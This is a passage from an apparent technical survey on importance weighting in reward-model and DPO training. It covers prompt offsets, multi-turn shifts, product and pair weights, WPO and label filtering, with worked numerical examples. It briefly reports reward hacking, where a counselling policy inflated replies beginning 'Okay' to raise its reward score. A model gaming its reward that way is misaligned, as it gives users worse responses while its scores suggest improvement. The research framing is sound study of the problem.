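Ignoring the offset can even help. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study numerical ratings from people that may include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, for example because raters mark medical answers more strictly. Learning from differences between ratings for the same prompt removes the error this offset causes. But for reward models that are linear in fixed features, using differences can make the estimates noisier, so neither differences nor raw ratings are always better.

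The offset matters when a developer chooses among responses to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true qualities of 3 and 2, and two responses to another have 1 and 0. Keeping the two best responses gives an average quality of 2.5. A reward model that adds 2.5 to both true scores for the second prompt has the same Bradley-Terry loss as one that outputs the true scores, but selecting by its scores keeps the responses with qualities 3 and 1, for an average of 2.

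Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected 30% of the responses to 378 prompts. The selected responses' ratings averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then adjusted each reward model score by subtracting the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

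The original scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even for the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss doesn't require this. A likely reason is that a reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so features that mark a good response to one prompt also raise scores for other prompts.

Ratings can supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The model without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a test of within-prompt accuracy would have favoured the model that selected lower-rated responses. It isn't clear how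 much the better selection helps in practice, because a preliminary experiment found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with the original and the adjusted scores.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Asking people to compare responses to different prompts would also reveal the offset. The margin between response y to prompt x and response y' to prompt x' contains c(x) − c(x'), which no longer cancels. The weight also changes, to w(x)·w(x') if the developer draws the two prompts independently. In the example above, this gives 0.0625 for two chat prompts, 1 for one of each, and 16 for two coding prompts.

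Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose comparisons across prompts for another reason. They assume that labellers make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is large, and prove that, under fairly general conditions, this difference is larger on average between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt. In one of their examples, the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and labellers identify the better of two responses to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies from prompt to prompt, with a variance of 3, the formula behind that figure gives 77.8% for comparisons across prompts.

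Reinforcement learning depends on comparing responses to the same prompt, but many of these extra correct labels may only show which prompt tends to get better responses. In the example with a variance of 3, three quarters of the variation in the reward differences comes from the prompts. Sun and colleagues tested reward models by using them to choose the best of 500 responses to the same prompt. With 40,000 training comparisons, models trained across prompts still chose better responses than models trained within prompts. The advantage was large when the two responses to each training prompt were of similar quality, but shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses.

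But the labels in these experiments came from another reward model, which scores every response on one common scale. People may not have such a scale. It is hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that comparisons across prompts make sense if people judge by a single reward function. A single function seems plausible for two wordings of the same question, but the paper warns that the function might change so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns on one doesn't transfer to another.

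### Where prompt shifts come from

Developers often choose the prompts for reinforcement learning separately from those for the preference data. Apple, for example, collected preference data to train a reward model and then selected prompts for reinforcement learning (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025). The mix of users can also change after the preference data are collected, for example when a chat assistant becomes popular with programmers.

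Some teams avoid the first kind of mismatch instead of correcting it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took its reinforcement learning prompts from the preference dataset, after finding that prompts unlike those in the dataset often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It also left out mathematics prompts, for which the team trusted automatic checks more than the reward model. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes choosing prompts meant to mirror the preference data, but the team then removed prompts for which the reward model gave all responses similar scores and reduced the share that were too easy. Filters of this kind create a new prompt shift, so the target frequency in the weight should be the frequency after filtering.

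Filtering by score can also bring back the offset problem. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selects prompts with low reward scores, which it finds less prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better responses. The method first normalizes scores within each domain. This removes differences between domains, but an arbitrary offset for a single prompt can still determine whether the method selects it.

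### When earlier replies become part of the prompt

In a conversation, the prompt for each new reply includes everything before it. A change in the policy therefore changes the later prompts, even if users start their conversations as before. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write s_h for the conversation up to the user's h-th message. Its probability is

P(s_h) = P(x_1)·Π_{i<h} π(y_i|s_i)·T(x_{i+1}|s_i, y_i),

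where T is the probability of the user's next message. If users start conversations and react to replies in the same way under both policies, P(x_1) and T cancel from the weight:

w(s_h) = Π_{i<h} π_t(y_i|s_i)/π_1(y_i|s_i).

The prompt weight is then a product of response ratios from the earlier turns. Comparing only the probabilities of the latest two replies would miss this weight, which can become extreme. If each earlier reply is twice as probable under the current policy, the weight is 2 at the second turn, 16 at the fifth and 512 at the tenth.

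*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured a related mismatch between a model and the expert model it had learned to imitate. The distance between their histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on how much such differences can change a policy's total reward. If two policies differ by the same amount ε at every turn, the bound is proportional to 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

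Instead of weighting old conversations, a developer can generate new ones with the current policy and a simulated user. Gao, Zhan and colleagues compared the two sources of earlier turns for three training algorithms. In every case, the current policy wrote the final replies used for training. The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the model it started from:

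| Algorithm | Turn 1, dataset histories | Turn 1, new histories | Turn 5, dataset histories | Turn 5, new histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.2 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| REBEL | 60.0 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| RLOO | 48.4 | 46.2 | 42.6 | 46.2 |

New histories helped all three algorithms at the fifth turn but not consistently at the first, as expected if the mismatch builds up during a conversation. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so only REBEL's gain is clear by itself. Part of the improvement may also come from using the same simulated user in training and testing.

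If the simulated user is unrealistic, T no longer cancels and the simulation introduces its own shift. Wang and colleagues found that training on new conversations raised accuracy in a mathematics dialogue task from 85.0% to 89.3%, but lowered the score in a document-editing task from 33.8 to 26.1. After they trained the simulator on example conversations, the results improved to 91.5% and 34.6. A larger language model played the user in those examples, so the results don't show how closely the simulator matched real people.

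New conversations don't update the reward model either, unless people label them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a live conversation, such replies become part of the next prompt, so the reward model must score responses to histories that may be rare in its training data. Reward hacking still occurred when they trained the policy on whole conversations with a simulated user.

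## What does a weight on each response correct?

Suppose reinforcement learning has changed the policy, but the prompts and the way people judge responses have stayed the same. Some responses are now more common and others rarer, but the prompt weight is 1 for every comparison. A weight that corrects for this change has to depend on the responses.

### Deriving the product weight

Ackermann and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate on comparisons between two new responses from the current policy, π_t. They only have old comparisons between responses from the initial policy, π_1. Their weight starts from the full importance weight, which multiplies the prompt, pair and label ratios. Assume that the prompts for reinforcement learning have the same distribution as those in the comparisons, and that people would judge a given pair as before. The prompt and label ratios are then both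 1, which leaves

w = μ_T(y, y' | x) / μ_S(y, y' | x).

Finally, assume that the two old responses are independent draws from π_1 and that the two target responses are independent draws from π_t. For two different responses, the source probability is 2·π_1(y|x)·π_1(y'|x) and the target probability is 2·π_t(y|x)·π_t(y'|x). The result is the product weight:

w = [π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x)] · [π_t(y'|x)/π_1(y'|x)].

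Below, ρ(y) stands for the ratio π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x), so the product weight is ρ(y)·ρ(y').

To compute this weight, a developer must know π_1 and calculate the probability it gives each response in the dataset. This is easy with access to the model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But small changes in token probabilities compound. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the response becomes 7.3 times as probable, and a comparison of two such responses has a weight of 53. Weights this large reduce precision even when they are correct.

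If the prompts change as well, the developer can multiply the product weight by the prompt weight. Responses from an unknown model are harder to weight because the denominator is unknown, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. If the choice of one response depended on the other, the pair distribution no longer splits into two factors, so the weight has to be calculated for the pair as a whole.

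The product weight averages 1 for every prompt, because summing π_1(y|x)·π_1(y'|x)·ρ(y)·ρ(y') over all pairs gives the total probability of two draws from π_t, which is 1. It therefore changes which pairs count most within a prompt without changing how much the prompt counts.

### An example with three lengths

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward model scores a response as θ times its length, so it can't represent a reward that peaks in the middle. The initial policy produces the three responses with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the current policy produces them with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

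| Lengths compared | People prefer the longer | Share of pairs, initial policy | Share of pairs, current policy | Product weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 40.5% | 9% | 0.22 |
| 2 and 3 | 26.9% | 9% | 40.5% | 4.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 9% | 9% | 1 |

The remaining 41.5% of pairs contain two responses of equal length. Their margin is zero for any θ, so they don't affect the fit. For the other pairs, setting the derivative of the unweighted loss to zero gives

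0.405·[σ(θ) − 0.731] + 0.09·[σ(θ) − 0.269] + 0.09·2·[σ(2θ) − 0.5] = 0.

The last term has an extra factor of 2 because the lengths differ by two units. The solution is θ = +0.35. Most of the informative comparisons are between lengths 1 and 2, where people prefer the longer response, so the reward model learns to favour longer responses.

Under the current policy, most of the informative comparisons are between lengths 2 and 3, where people prefer the shorter response. Swapping 0.405 and 0.09 in the equation gives θ = −0.35. The product weights make the same swap in the old comparisons, since 0.405 × 0.22 is 0.09 and 0.09 × 4.5 is 0.405. The weighted fit therefore has a slope of −0.35 without any new labels.

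The weighted reward model now scores length 1 above length 2, although people prefer length 2. The weights have moved the error to pairs that the current policy rarely produces. A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn the scores 0, 1 and 0 with or without the weights.

### The target behind each combination

There are other ways to combine ρ(y) and ρ(y'). Pukdee and colleagues showed that the loss is an average of divergences, weighted by the pair distribution. Multiplying that distribution by w therefore shows how much each pair counts in a weighted fit.

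Take the average of the two ratios, ½·[ρ(y) + ρ(y')]. Multiplied by the source probability 2·π_1(y|x)·π_1(y'|x), it gives

π_t(y|x)·π_1(y'|x) + π_1(y|x)·π_t(y'|x).

This is the probability of getting the two responses by drawing one from the current policy and the other from the initial policy. So the averaged weight is correct for comparing a new response with an old one, but not for comparing two new ones.

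Weighting a pair by the geometric mean, √[ρ(y)·ρ(y')], corresponds to drawing both responses from an intermediate policy whose probabilities are proportional to √[π_1(y|x)·π_t(y|x)]. More generally, raising the product ρ(y)·ρ(y') to a power η between 0 and 1 corresponds to an intermediate policy proportional to π_1^(1−η)·π_t^η. Ackermann and colleagues use such a power to reduce the variance of their weights.

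In the length example, the four choices give these results:

| Weight | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | Pairs it aims at | Slope | Loss on current policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two draws from π_1 | +0.35 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.61 | 2.75 | 2.36 | One draw from π_t, one from π_1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Geometric mean | 0.47 | 2.12 | 1 | Two draws from the intermediate policy | 0 | 0.693 |
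| Product | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1 | Two draws from π_t | −0.35 | 0.672 |

The last column leaves out pairs of equal length. The averaged weight gives a slope of 0 because, with one new and one old response, comparisons of 1 with 2 and of 2 with 3 are equally common, so their opposite preferences cancel.

As a side effect, the geometric mean reduces the influence of the prompts on which the policy has changed most, unless the developer rescales the weights for each prompt. Its average over the pairs in this example is 0.76, compared with 1 for a prompt whose responses haven't changed.

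Researchers who collect new comparisons during training have chosen several targets. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, compare one response from the latest policy with one from a fixed reference policy, the same target as the averaged weight has. They refit the model of people's preferences and compute the best policy for it. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But they assume that the candidate models include the true one, so the proof doesn't show that this target is better for a misspecified reward model.

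*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a more general scheme, in which the second response comes from any sampling policy π_s that the developer chooses. Imitating this with old comparisons requires the weight

w = ½·[π_t(y|x)·π_s(y'|x) + π_s(y|x)·π_t(y'|x)] / [π_1(y|x)·π_1(y'|x)].

This is the averaged weight if π_s is the initial policy and the product weight if π_s is the current policy. *PILAF* (2025) draws half of its pairs from the current policy and the other half from policies that interpolate and extrapolate between the current policy and a reference policy. The weight for such a mixture is the average of the weights for its two halves.

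### Weighting only the preferred response

If a developer multiplies each comparison's loss by ρ(y_w), the winning response's ratio, even a flexible reward model learns the true reward plus log ρ(y), no matter how much data it trains on, as shown earlier.

In the length example, a reward model with a separate score for each length would learn the following:

| Length | True reward | log(π_t/π_1) | Learned reward |
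|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1.50 | +1.50 |

People prefer length 2 to length 1 in 73% of comparisons, and to length 3 just as often, but the model predicts 92% and 38%. Length 3 now has the highest score, although the model could have fit the preferences correctly and would have done so with unweighted training.

The reward model with a single slope does no better. Weighting only the winner changes its slope from +0.35 to +1.50, but the right slope for the current policy's pairs is −0.35. The model's loss on those pairs is 1.232, far above the 0.693 it would get by giving every response the same score.

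The usual penalty on the policy is too weak to offset the error, since it subtracts only β times the logarithm that the faulty reward adds. When reinforcement learning resumes with β = 0.05, the default that Ackermann and colleagues use, the bonus for moving away from the initial policy is 20 times the penalty. Further training would make the favoured responses even more common, and they would get a larger bonus the next time the developer refitted the reward model.

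Weighting only the winner also changes how much each prompt counts. The average of ρ(y_w) over a prompt's comparisons is twice the probability that people prefer a response from π_t to one from π_1. The average weight is 1.5 for a prompt on which π_t wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 for one on which it wins 25% of the time. The reward model therefore learns least from the prompts on which the policy has got worse.

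A weight that depends on which response wins has the same effect as selecting data with a probability that depends on the label. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, show that such selection adds log(a₁/a₀) to the log-odds, where a₁ and a₀ are the probabilities of keeping an observation with label 1 and label 0. This shift may differ from one input to another.

Fithian and Hastie deliberately select observations this way to save computation, then subtract the known shift. The same correction works for the flexible reward model, where subtracting log ρ(y) from the learned rewards of −1.50, 1 and 1.50 recovers 0, 1 and 0. It fails for the model with a single slope, where subtracting the shift changes +1.50 to 0, not −0.35.

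They warn about such failures when a model is misspecified and give an invented example. Eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the statistical model allows only one effect for both groups. The oatmeal coefficient is +1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but −0.83 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even after the standard correction.

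*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) rules out this kind of error by requiring the weight to be independent of the label, given the pair. Its weight reduces the influence of pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable. It uses the average uncertainty of the two responses, so swapping the winner and loser doesn't change it. The product and averaged weights also have this property. Weighting only the loser would subtract log ρ(y) from the reward. Multiplying both ratios works because the two shifts cancel.

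### The product weight in direct preference optimization

DPO has the same mismatch between old responses and a changing policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each comparison's DPO loss by the product weight. They prove that the weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss on two new responses from the current policy, if the old and current policies can produce the same responses.

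In DPO, the weight also corrects the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. DPO has no separate penalty term, but when the policy is still close to π_1, its loss contains a term proportional to ½·[log ρ(y) − log ρ(y')]², which acts as one. If both responses are independent draws from some policy p, the average gradient of this term is

2·E_p[log ρ·∇log π_t] − 2·E_p[log ρ]·E_p[∇log π_t].

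When p is the current policy, E_p[∇log π_t] is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. The remaining term is twice the gradient of KL(π_t ‖ π_1), the penalty RLHF normally uses. When p is the initial policy, the second term generally isn't zero. Nguyen and colleagues show that it lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing responses in the training data. The policy can then shift towards responses that nobody has compared.

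In a small test problem with four possible responses, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty when the penalty was strong, with or without weights. When the penalty was weak, the weighted gradient stayed close to the direction of the KL penalty's gradient, but the unweighted one could point in roughly the opposite direction.

Nguyen and colleagues show that if the current policy produces responses that the initial policy π_1 never could, the weighted loss corresponds only to the current policy restricted to responses that π_1 can produce. Suppose the initial policy in the length example had produced lengths 1 and 2 equally often and never length 3. The only informative old comparisons would be between lengths 1 and 2, each with a weight of 0.18. Because these weights are equal, the fitted slope would be +1 with or without them,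 although the current policy's pairs require −0.35.

Nguyen and colleagues call this restriction a possible "blessing in disguise" for DPO, because the policy gets no updates where it has no labels. This argument doesn't apply to a separate reward model, which will still have to score a response of length 3 during reinforcement learning. A slope of +1 gives that response the highest score.

In DPO, the policy being trained determines the weights, so it could reduce its loss by making badly predicted pairs improbable instead of predicting them better. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient prevents this. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because its parameters don't affect the weights.

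### Weighted Preference Optimization

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies the DPO loss by a factor for each response, but the product of the two factors is π_t(y_w|x)·π_t(y_l|x), without division by the probabilities under the initial policy. Multiplying this product by the source probability 2·π_1(y_w|x)·π_1(y_l|x) corresponds to drawing two responses from a policy with probabilities proportional to π_1(y|x)·π_t(y|x). A response counts heavily only if it is probable under both policies. In the length example, this target policy produces lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 15%, 69% and 15%, and the fitted slope is 0.

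Zhou and colleagues derive their weight differently. They imagine drawing a prompt from the dataset and two responses from the current policy, and keeping the pair only if the dataset contains a label for it. Over many draws, each labelled pair appears with a frequency proportional to π_t(y_w|x)·π_t(y_l|x). This reasoning is correct if the dataset lists every pair once. If we listed each pair of lengths once, with its preference rate, and applied the WPO weight, the slope would indeed be −0.35.

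But if the dataset is a sample from π_1, it contains more comparisons of the kinds that π_1 often produces. Removing duplicates wouldn't change this much for real text. Thousands of differently worded responses can have the same length, so nearly every pair is unique, but comparisons of lengths 1 and 2 would remain 4.5 times as common as those of lengths 2 and 3. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that WPO is a correct importance weight only if π_1 gives every response the same probability. They accept that this assumption may be reasonable when π_1 is unknown. It was unknown to Zhou and colleagues, who used about 63,000 comparisons of responses from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

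The probability of a whole response is extremely small and varies greatly between responses, so in practice Zhou and colleagues replace it in WPO's weight with the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, with a probability of 0.9 per token in one and 0.8 in the other. The first response is about 130,000 times as probable as the second, but its factor in the weight is only 1.125 times as large. The geometric mean makes the weights much more stable, but they no longer represent how often the policy would produce a pair.

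Leaving out the division also introduces an unintended prompt weight. If a policy chooses evenly between two responses to one prompt and among 100 responses to another, the raw weights are 0.25 and 0.0001. The first prompt then counts 2,500 times as much as the second, even if the policy hasn't changed. With the product weight, both weights would be 1.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the weights depended on how confident the model was about each prompt, so they divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a randomly drawn token, Σ_v π_t(v)², where v runs over all possible tokens. If each response in the two prompts above is a single token, this makes both weights 1. The division corrects for differences between prompts, but not for how often π_1 produced each response. In the length example, it would divide every weight by the same number, and the slope would stay at 0.

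### When the policy keeps moving

The product weight is correct for one particular π_t, and every policy update changes π_t. This may not matter much early in training. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that developers can drop importance weights while the current policy stays close to the one that generated the responses. If log ρ(y) is between −0.05 and 0.05 for every response, all product weights are between 0.90 and 1.11. But this condition is strict for long responses. If each token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more probable, the response's log ρ is about 2.

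The weights need updating as the policy changes, but refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation. In their main language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues instead refit it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also replace the initial policy in the penalty with the latest one, because the reward model should now be most accurate on that policy's responses.

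In the length example, if training finds the best policy for the fitted reward with a penalty strength of about 0.23, a slope of +0.35 moves the initial policy exactly to the current policy's probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the developer keeps the old reward model for another stage, the policy produces length 3 in 81% of cases, and the average true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.18.

With product weights, the new slope of −0.35 returns the policy to its initial probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the average true reward stays at 0.45. The product weights are then all 1, so the next refit gives +0.35 again. Each refit is the best possible one for the current policy, but the policy keeps alternating between the two distributions and never settles on length 2, which would earn a reward of 1.

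## When must the weight describe the pair as a whole?

The product weight assumes that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws given the prompt. But many teams pair responses on purpose, such as a good response with a bad one, an edited response with its original, or a large model's response with a small model's. In such data, each response can be as common as it would be under the current policy, while the pairs still occur at different rates than independent draws from that policy would produce.

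### When two response ratios are enough

Let m(y|x) be the share of response y among all responses to prompt x in the comparisons. For two different responses, we can write any pair distribution as

μ(y, y' | x) = 2·m(y|x)·m(y'|x)·κ(y, y' | x).

The factor κ compares how often two responses meet with how often they would meet by independent draws. It is 1 under independence, above 1 for pairs that the dataset favours, and 0 for pairs that never occur. Dividing the target by the source gives

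μ_T/μ_S = [m_T(y|x)/m_S(y|x)] · [m_T(y'|x)/m_S(y'|x)] · [κ_T(y, y' | x)/κ_S(y, y' | x)].

Two response ratios are therefore enough if κ is the same in both distributions. Ackermann and colleagues assume it is 1 in both. If κ differs, the weight has to be the ratio of the joint pair probabilities, which the frequencies of single responses don't determine.

A filter on pairs can also cancel. Suppose a team draws two responses from π_1 and keeps the pair with probability k(y, y'), which might depend on the difference in length. If the target consists of pairs from π_t that pass the same filter, the correct weight is

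w = ρ(y)·ρ(y')·Z_1/Z_t,

where Z_1 and Z_t are the shares of pairs that pass under each policy. The product weight then treats the pairs within a prompt correctly, but it may give the prompt as a whole too much or too little influence. If half of the pairs pass under π_1 and a quarter under π_t, it is too small by a factor of two. If the target has no filter, the weight becomes ρ(y)·ρ(y')·Z_1/k(y, y'), so the developer must know k, and no weight can restore pairs for which k is zero.

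### An example with two styles

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a list half the time and with prose the other half. The collected comparisons mostly pair a list with prose, while each target pair consists of two independent draws from the policy.

| Pair | Share of source | Share of target | Product weight | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and prose | 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Two lists | 5% | 25% | 1 | 5 |
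| Two prose responses | 5% | 25% | 1 | 5 |

The policy hasn't changed, so every response ratio is 1 and the product weight has no effect. Only a weight on the pair can correct the mismatch.

To see what this does to a reward model, let lists be 2 or 3 units long and prose 1 or 2 units, each equally often. The true reward is 2 points for a list, minus 1 point per unit of length. The reward model scores a response as θ times its length and can't recognize a list. Within a style, people prefer the shorter of two responses that differ by one unit 73.1% of the time. In mixed pairs, however, people tend to prefer the list, which is usually longer. Setting the derivative of the unweighted loss to zero gives

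0.45·[σ(θ) − 0.731] + 0.225·2·[σ(2θ) − 0.5] + 0.05·[σ(θ) − 0.269] = 0.

The first two terms come from mixed pairs and the last from pairs of the same style. The solution is θ = +0.27, so the reward model scores long responses higher. With the pair weights, the slope becomes 0, the best value for the target.

If the source had contained only mixed pairs, each would need a weight of 0.5. Because the weights would all be equal, the slope would stay at +0.32, and half of the target would have no data. A more flexible reward model could still learn how two lists compare if both had been compared with the same prose response, since the margin between the lists is the difference between their margins over that response. In most real datasets a response occurs only once, so the reward model has to link comparisons through features that different responses share.

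### Two models and many models

The 90% in this example is plausible. If one model writes lists 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, 90.5% of the pairs comparing them are mixed.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) builds data this way. In its best dataset, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every preferred response and the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote every rejected one, for 264,806 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. Both projects used the pairs to preference-tune a policy, not to train a separate reward model, but DPO, the method *Olmo 3* uses, minimizes the same Bradley-Terry loss.

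Neither model sees what the other wrote, so the two responses are independent as long as the dataset records their authors. If model a wrote y and model b wrote y', the weight for two draws from π_t is

[π_t(y|x)/a(y|x)] · [π_t(y'|x)/b(y'|x)].

If the data records who wrote each response, each response has its own ratio, with its author's probability in the denominator. If the data doesn't record which response came from author a and which from author b, the source probability of the pair is a(y|x)·b(y'|x) + a(y'|x)·b(y|x). This sum doesn't split into one factor per response, so the weight must describe the pair as a whole. For example, if one author usually writes lists and the other usually writes prose, then when one response is a list, the other is probably prose.

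Pooling data from many models creates the opposite dependence if each model's responses face only each other. Let c_k be the share of comparisons from model k. The pair distribution is then

μ(y, y' | x) = 2·Σ_k c_k·π_k(y|x)·π_k(y'|x),

which generally differs from the product of the two average probabilities. For example, take equal numbers of pairs from a model that writes 90% lists and one that writes 10% lists. Half of all responses are lists, and each model's two responses are independent. But 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the pairs have two responses of the same style, because both come from the same model. For a target with half mixed pairs, the weights are 2.8 for mixed pairs and 0.61 for the rest. If the developer knows which model produced each pair, dividing by that model's own two probabilities gives a correct weight without any joint calculation.

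In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments on 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 models, always taking the two responses to a prompt from different models. This rule makes unlike pairs more common than independent draws would, but only slightly when the pool is large. For example, suppose a pool has 16 models, half of which write lists 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. Choosing two different models at random pairs a list with a non-list 52% of the time, compared with 50% for independent draws.

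### Choosing pairs from several samples

Another common practice is to sample several responses and keep only the best and the worst. Suppose the team draws n responses independently and ranks them by some score. Two responses whose percentiles in the policy's score distribution differ by a gap g, between 0 and 1, then meet

[n(n − 1)/2]·g^(n−2)

times as often as in random pairs. For four samples this is 6g². Responses 90 percentile points apart meet 4.9 times as often, and responses 10 points apart only 0.06 times as often. Restoring random pairs would require weights of 0.21 and 17. No product of two response ratios can supply them, because the gap depends on both responses.

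Teams have good reasons to choose such pairs. The *Olmo 3* team started with an older pipeline in which GPT-4o judged responses from a pool of models. Replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 and updating the pool brought no gain over the old data, and the team suspected that most of the responses were too good to differ much. When they always included weaker models and used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 55.4 to 57.4.

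A team can also design the pair distribution explicitly. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) do this in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* because generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive. They draw a pool of responses independently from the initial policy and choose a probability for every pair in the pool, so that the labels are as informative as possible for the final policy. Eight responses form 28 pairs. If the design selects one pair with probability 1/7, a weight of (1/28)/(1/7) = 0.25 restores its share under random pairing. Here the denominator is known exactly. But Han and colleagues assume that the policy can represent the true preferences. Under that assumption, the design affects only precision, and weighting the pairs back to random would lose some of the benefit.

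A limit on length difference also applies to the pair as a whole. In the *Olmo 3* data for general chat, the two responses may differ in length by at most 100 tokens. Before filtering, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. The limit keeps the policy from learning that longer is better, but the filtered data contain no comparisons of a very long response with a short one.

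### Edited responses

The dependence is strongest when one response is an edited version of the other. *HelpSteer3* (2025) pairs good edits with bad ones, half of which are edits that ignored the feedback and half unchanged copies of the original. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) revises a response one disliked passage at a time. Pairing each version with the next gave 1,303 pairs, while every other method in the comparison had 277. Even pairs that differed by a single edit trained a better policy than ordinary pairs of sampled responses.

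When y is drawn from π_1 and an editor turns it into y' with probability e(y'|y, x), the second factor of the weight is π_t(y'|x)/e(y'|y, x). If the editor makes this edit one time in 100 and the policy gives each of the 200 tokens in y' a probability of 0.8, the factor is 0.8²⁰⁰/0.01, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The product weight wrongly puts π_1(y'|x) in the denominator, so it would be 1 if the policy hadn't changed. Two independent draws from a policy almost never differ by one small edit, so edited pairs have very low probability under the target distribution. Training on them may still improve a reward model's predictions for other pairs, but importance weighting doesn't explain why.

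### Filtering on the label

The rules for choosing pairs leave the label ratio at 1 if people judge the pairs afterwards in the usual way. But a filter based on those judgments shifts the log-odds whenever the chance of keeping a comparison depends on which response won, as in Fithian and Hastie's selection by label. A weight that is the same for both outcomes can't correct this shift.

This can happen even if the rule treats all responses alike. Suppose three people judge each pair independently, and the team keeps only unanimous decisions. If each person prefers y 73.1% of the time, all three choose y in 39.1% of cases and y' in 1.9%. In the data the team keeps, y wins 95.3% of the time, so the margin grows from 1 to 3. The filter triples every margin. A flexible reward model will still rank all responses correctly, but its scores will be three times too large. In reinforcement learning,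 this has the same effect as reducing the penalty strength β to a third of its value.

The filter also changes the pair distribution, because it keeps 41% of these comparisons but only 25% of those on which people are evenly split. A pair weight can correct this change. Correcting the labels as well requires an additional factor of 0.77 for comparisons that y won and 5.7 for those that y' won.

Real filters are often less extreme than this. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and left ties out of reward model training. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), on a speech-editing model, describes a stricter rule. People rated 20 responses per prompt on a five-point scale, and only pairs whose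 ratings differed by more than three points went into the training data. If the ratings are whole numbers, every remaining pair has one response rated 5 and the other rated 1.

Whether such a filter does harm depends on why people disagreed. If the minority votes were careless mistakes, removing them brings the labels closer to what people prefer. If they reflect differences in taste, removing them makes the reward model too confident. A limit on length difference avoids this problem as long as it applies whichever response won. A rule that removed only pairs with a much longer winner would filter on the label.

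### When winner and loser are independent

Pukdee and colleagues study a different kind of independence. The product weight requires the two responses to be independent before anyone judges them. Their condition is about the finished dataset, where knowing the winner must reveal nothing about the loser beyond what the prompt reveals. If winners follow a distribution p₊ and losers a distribution p₋, the odds that y beats y' are

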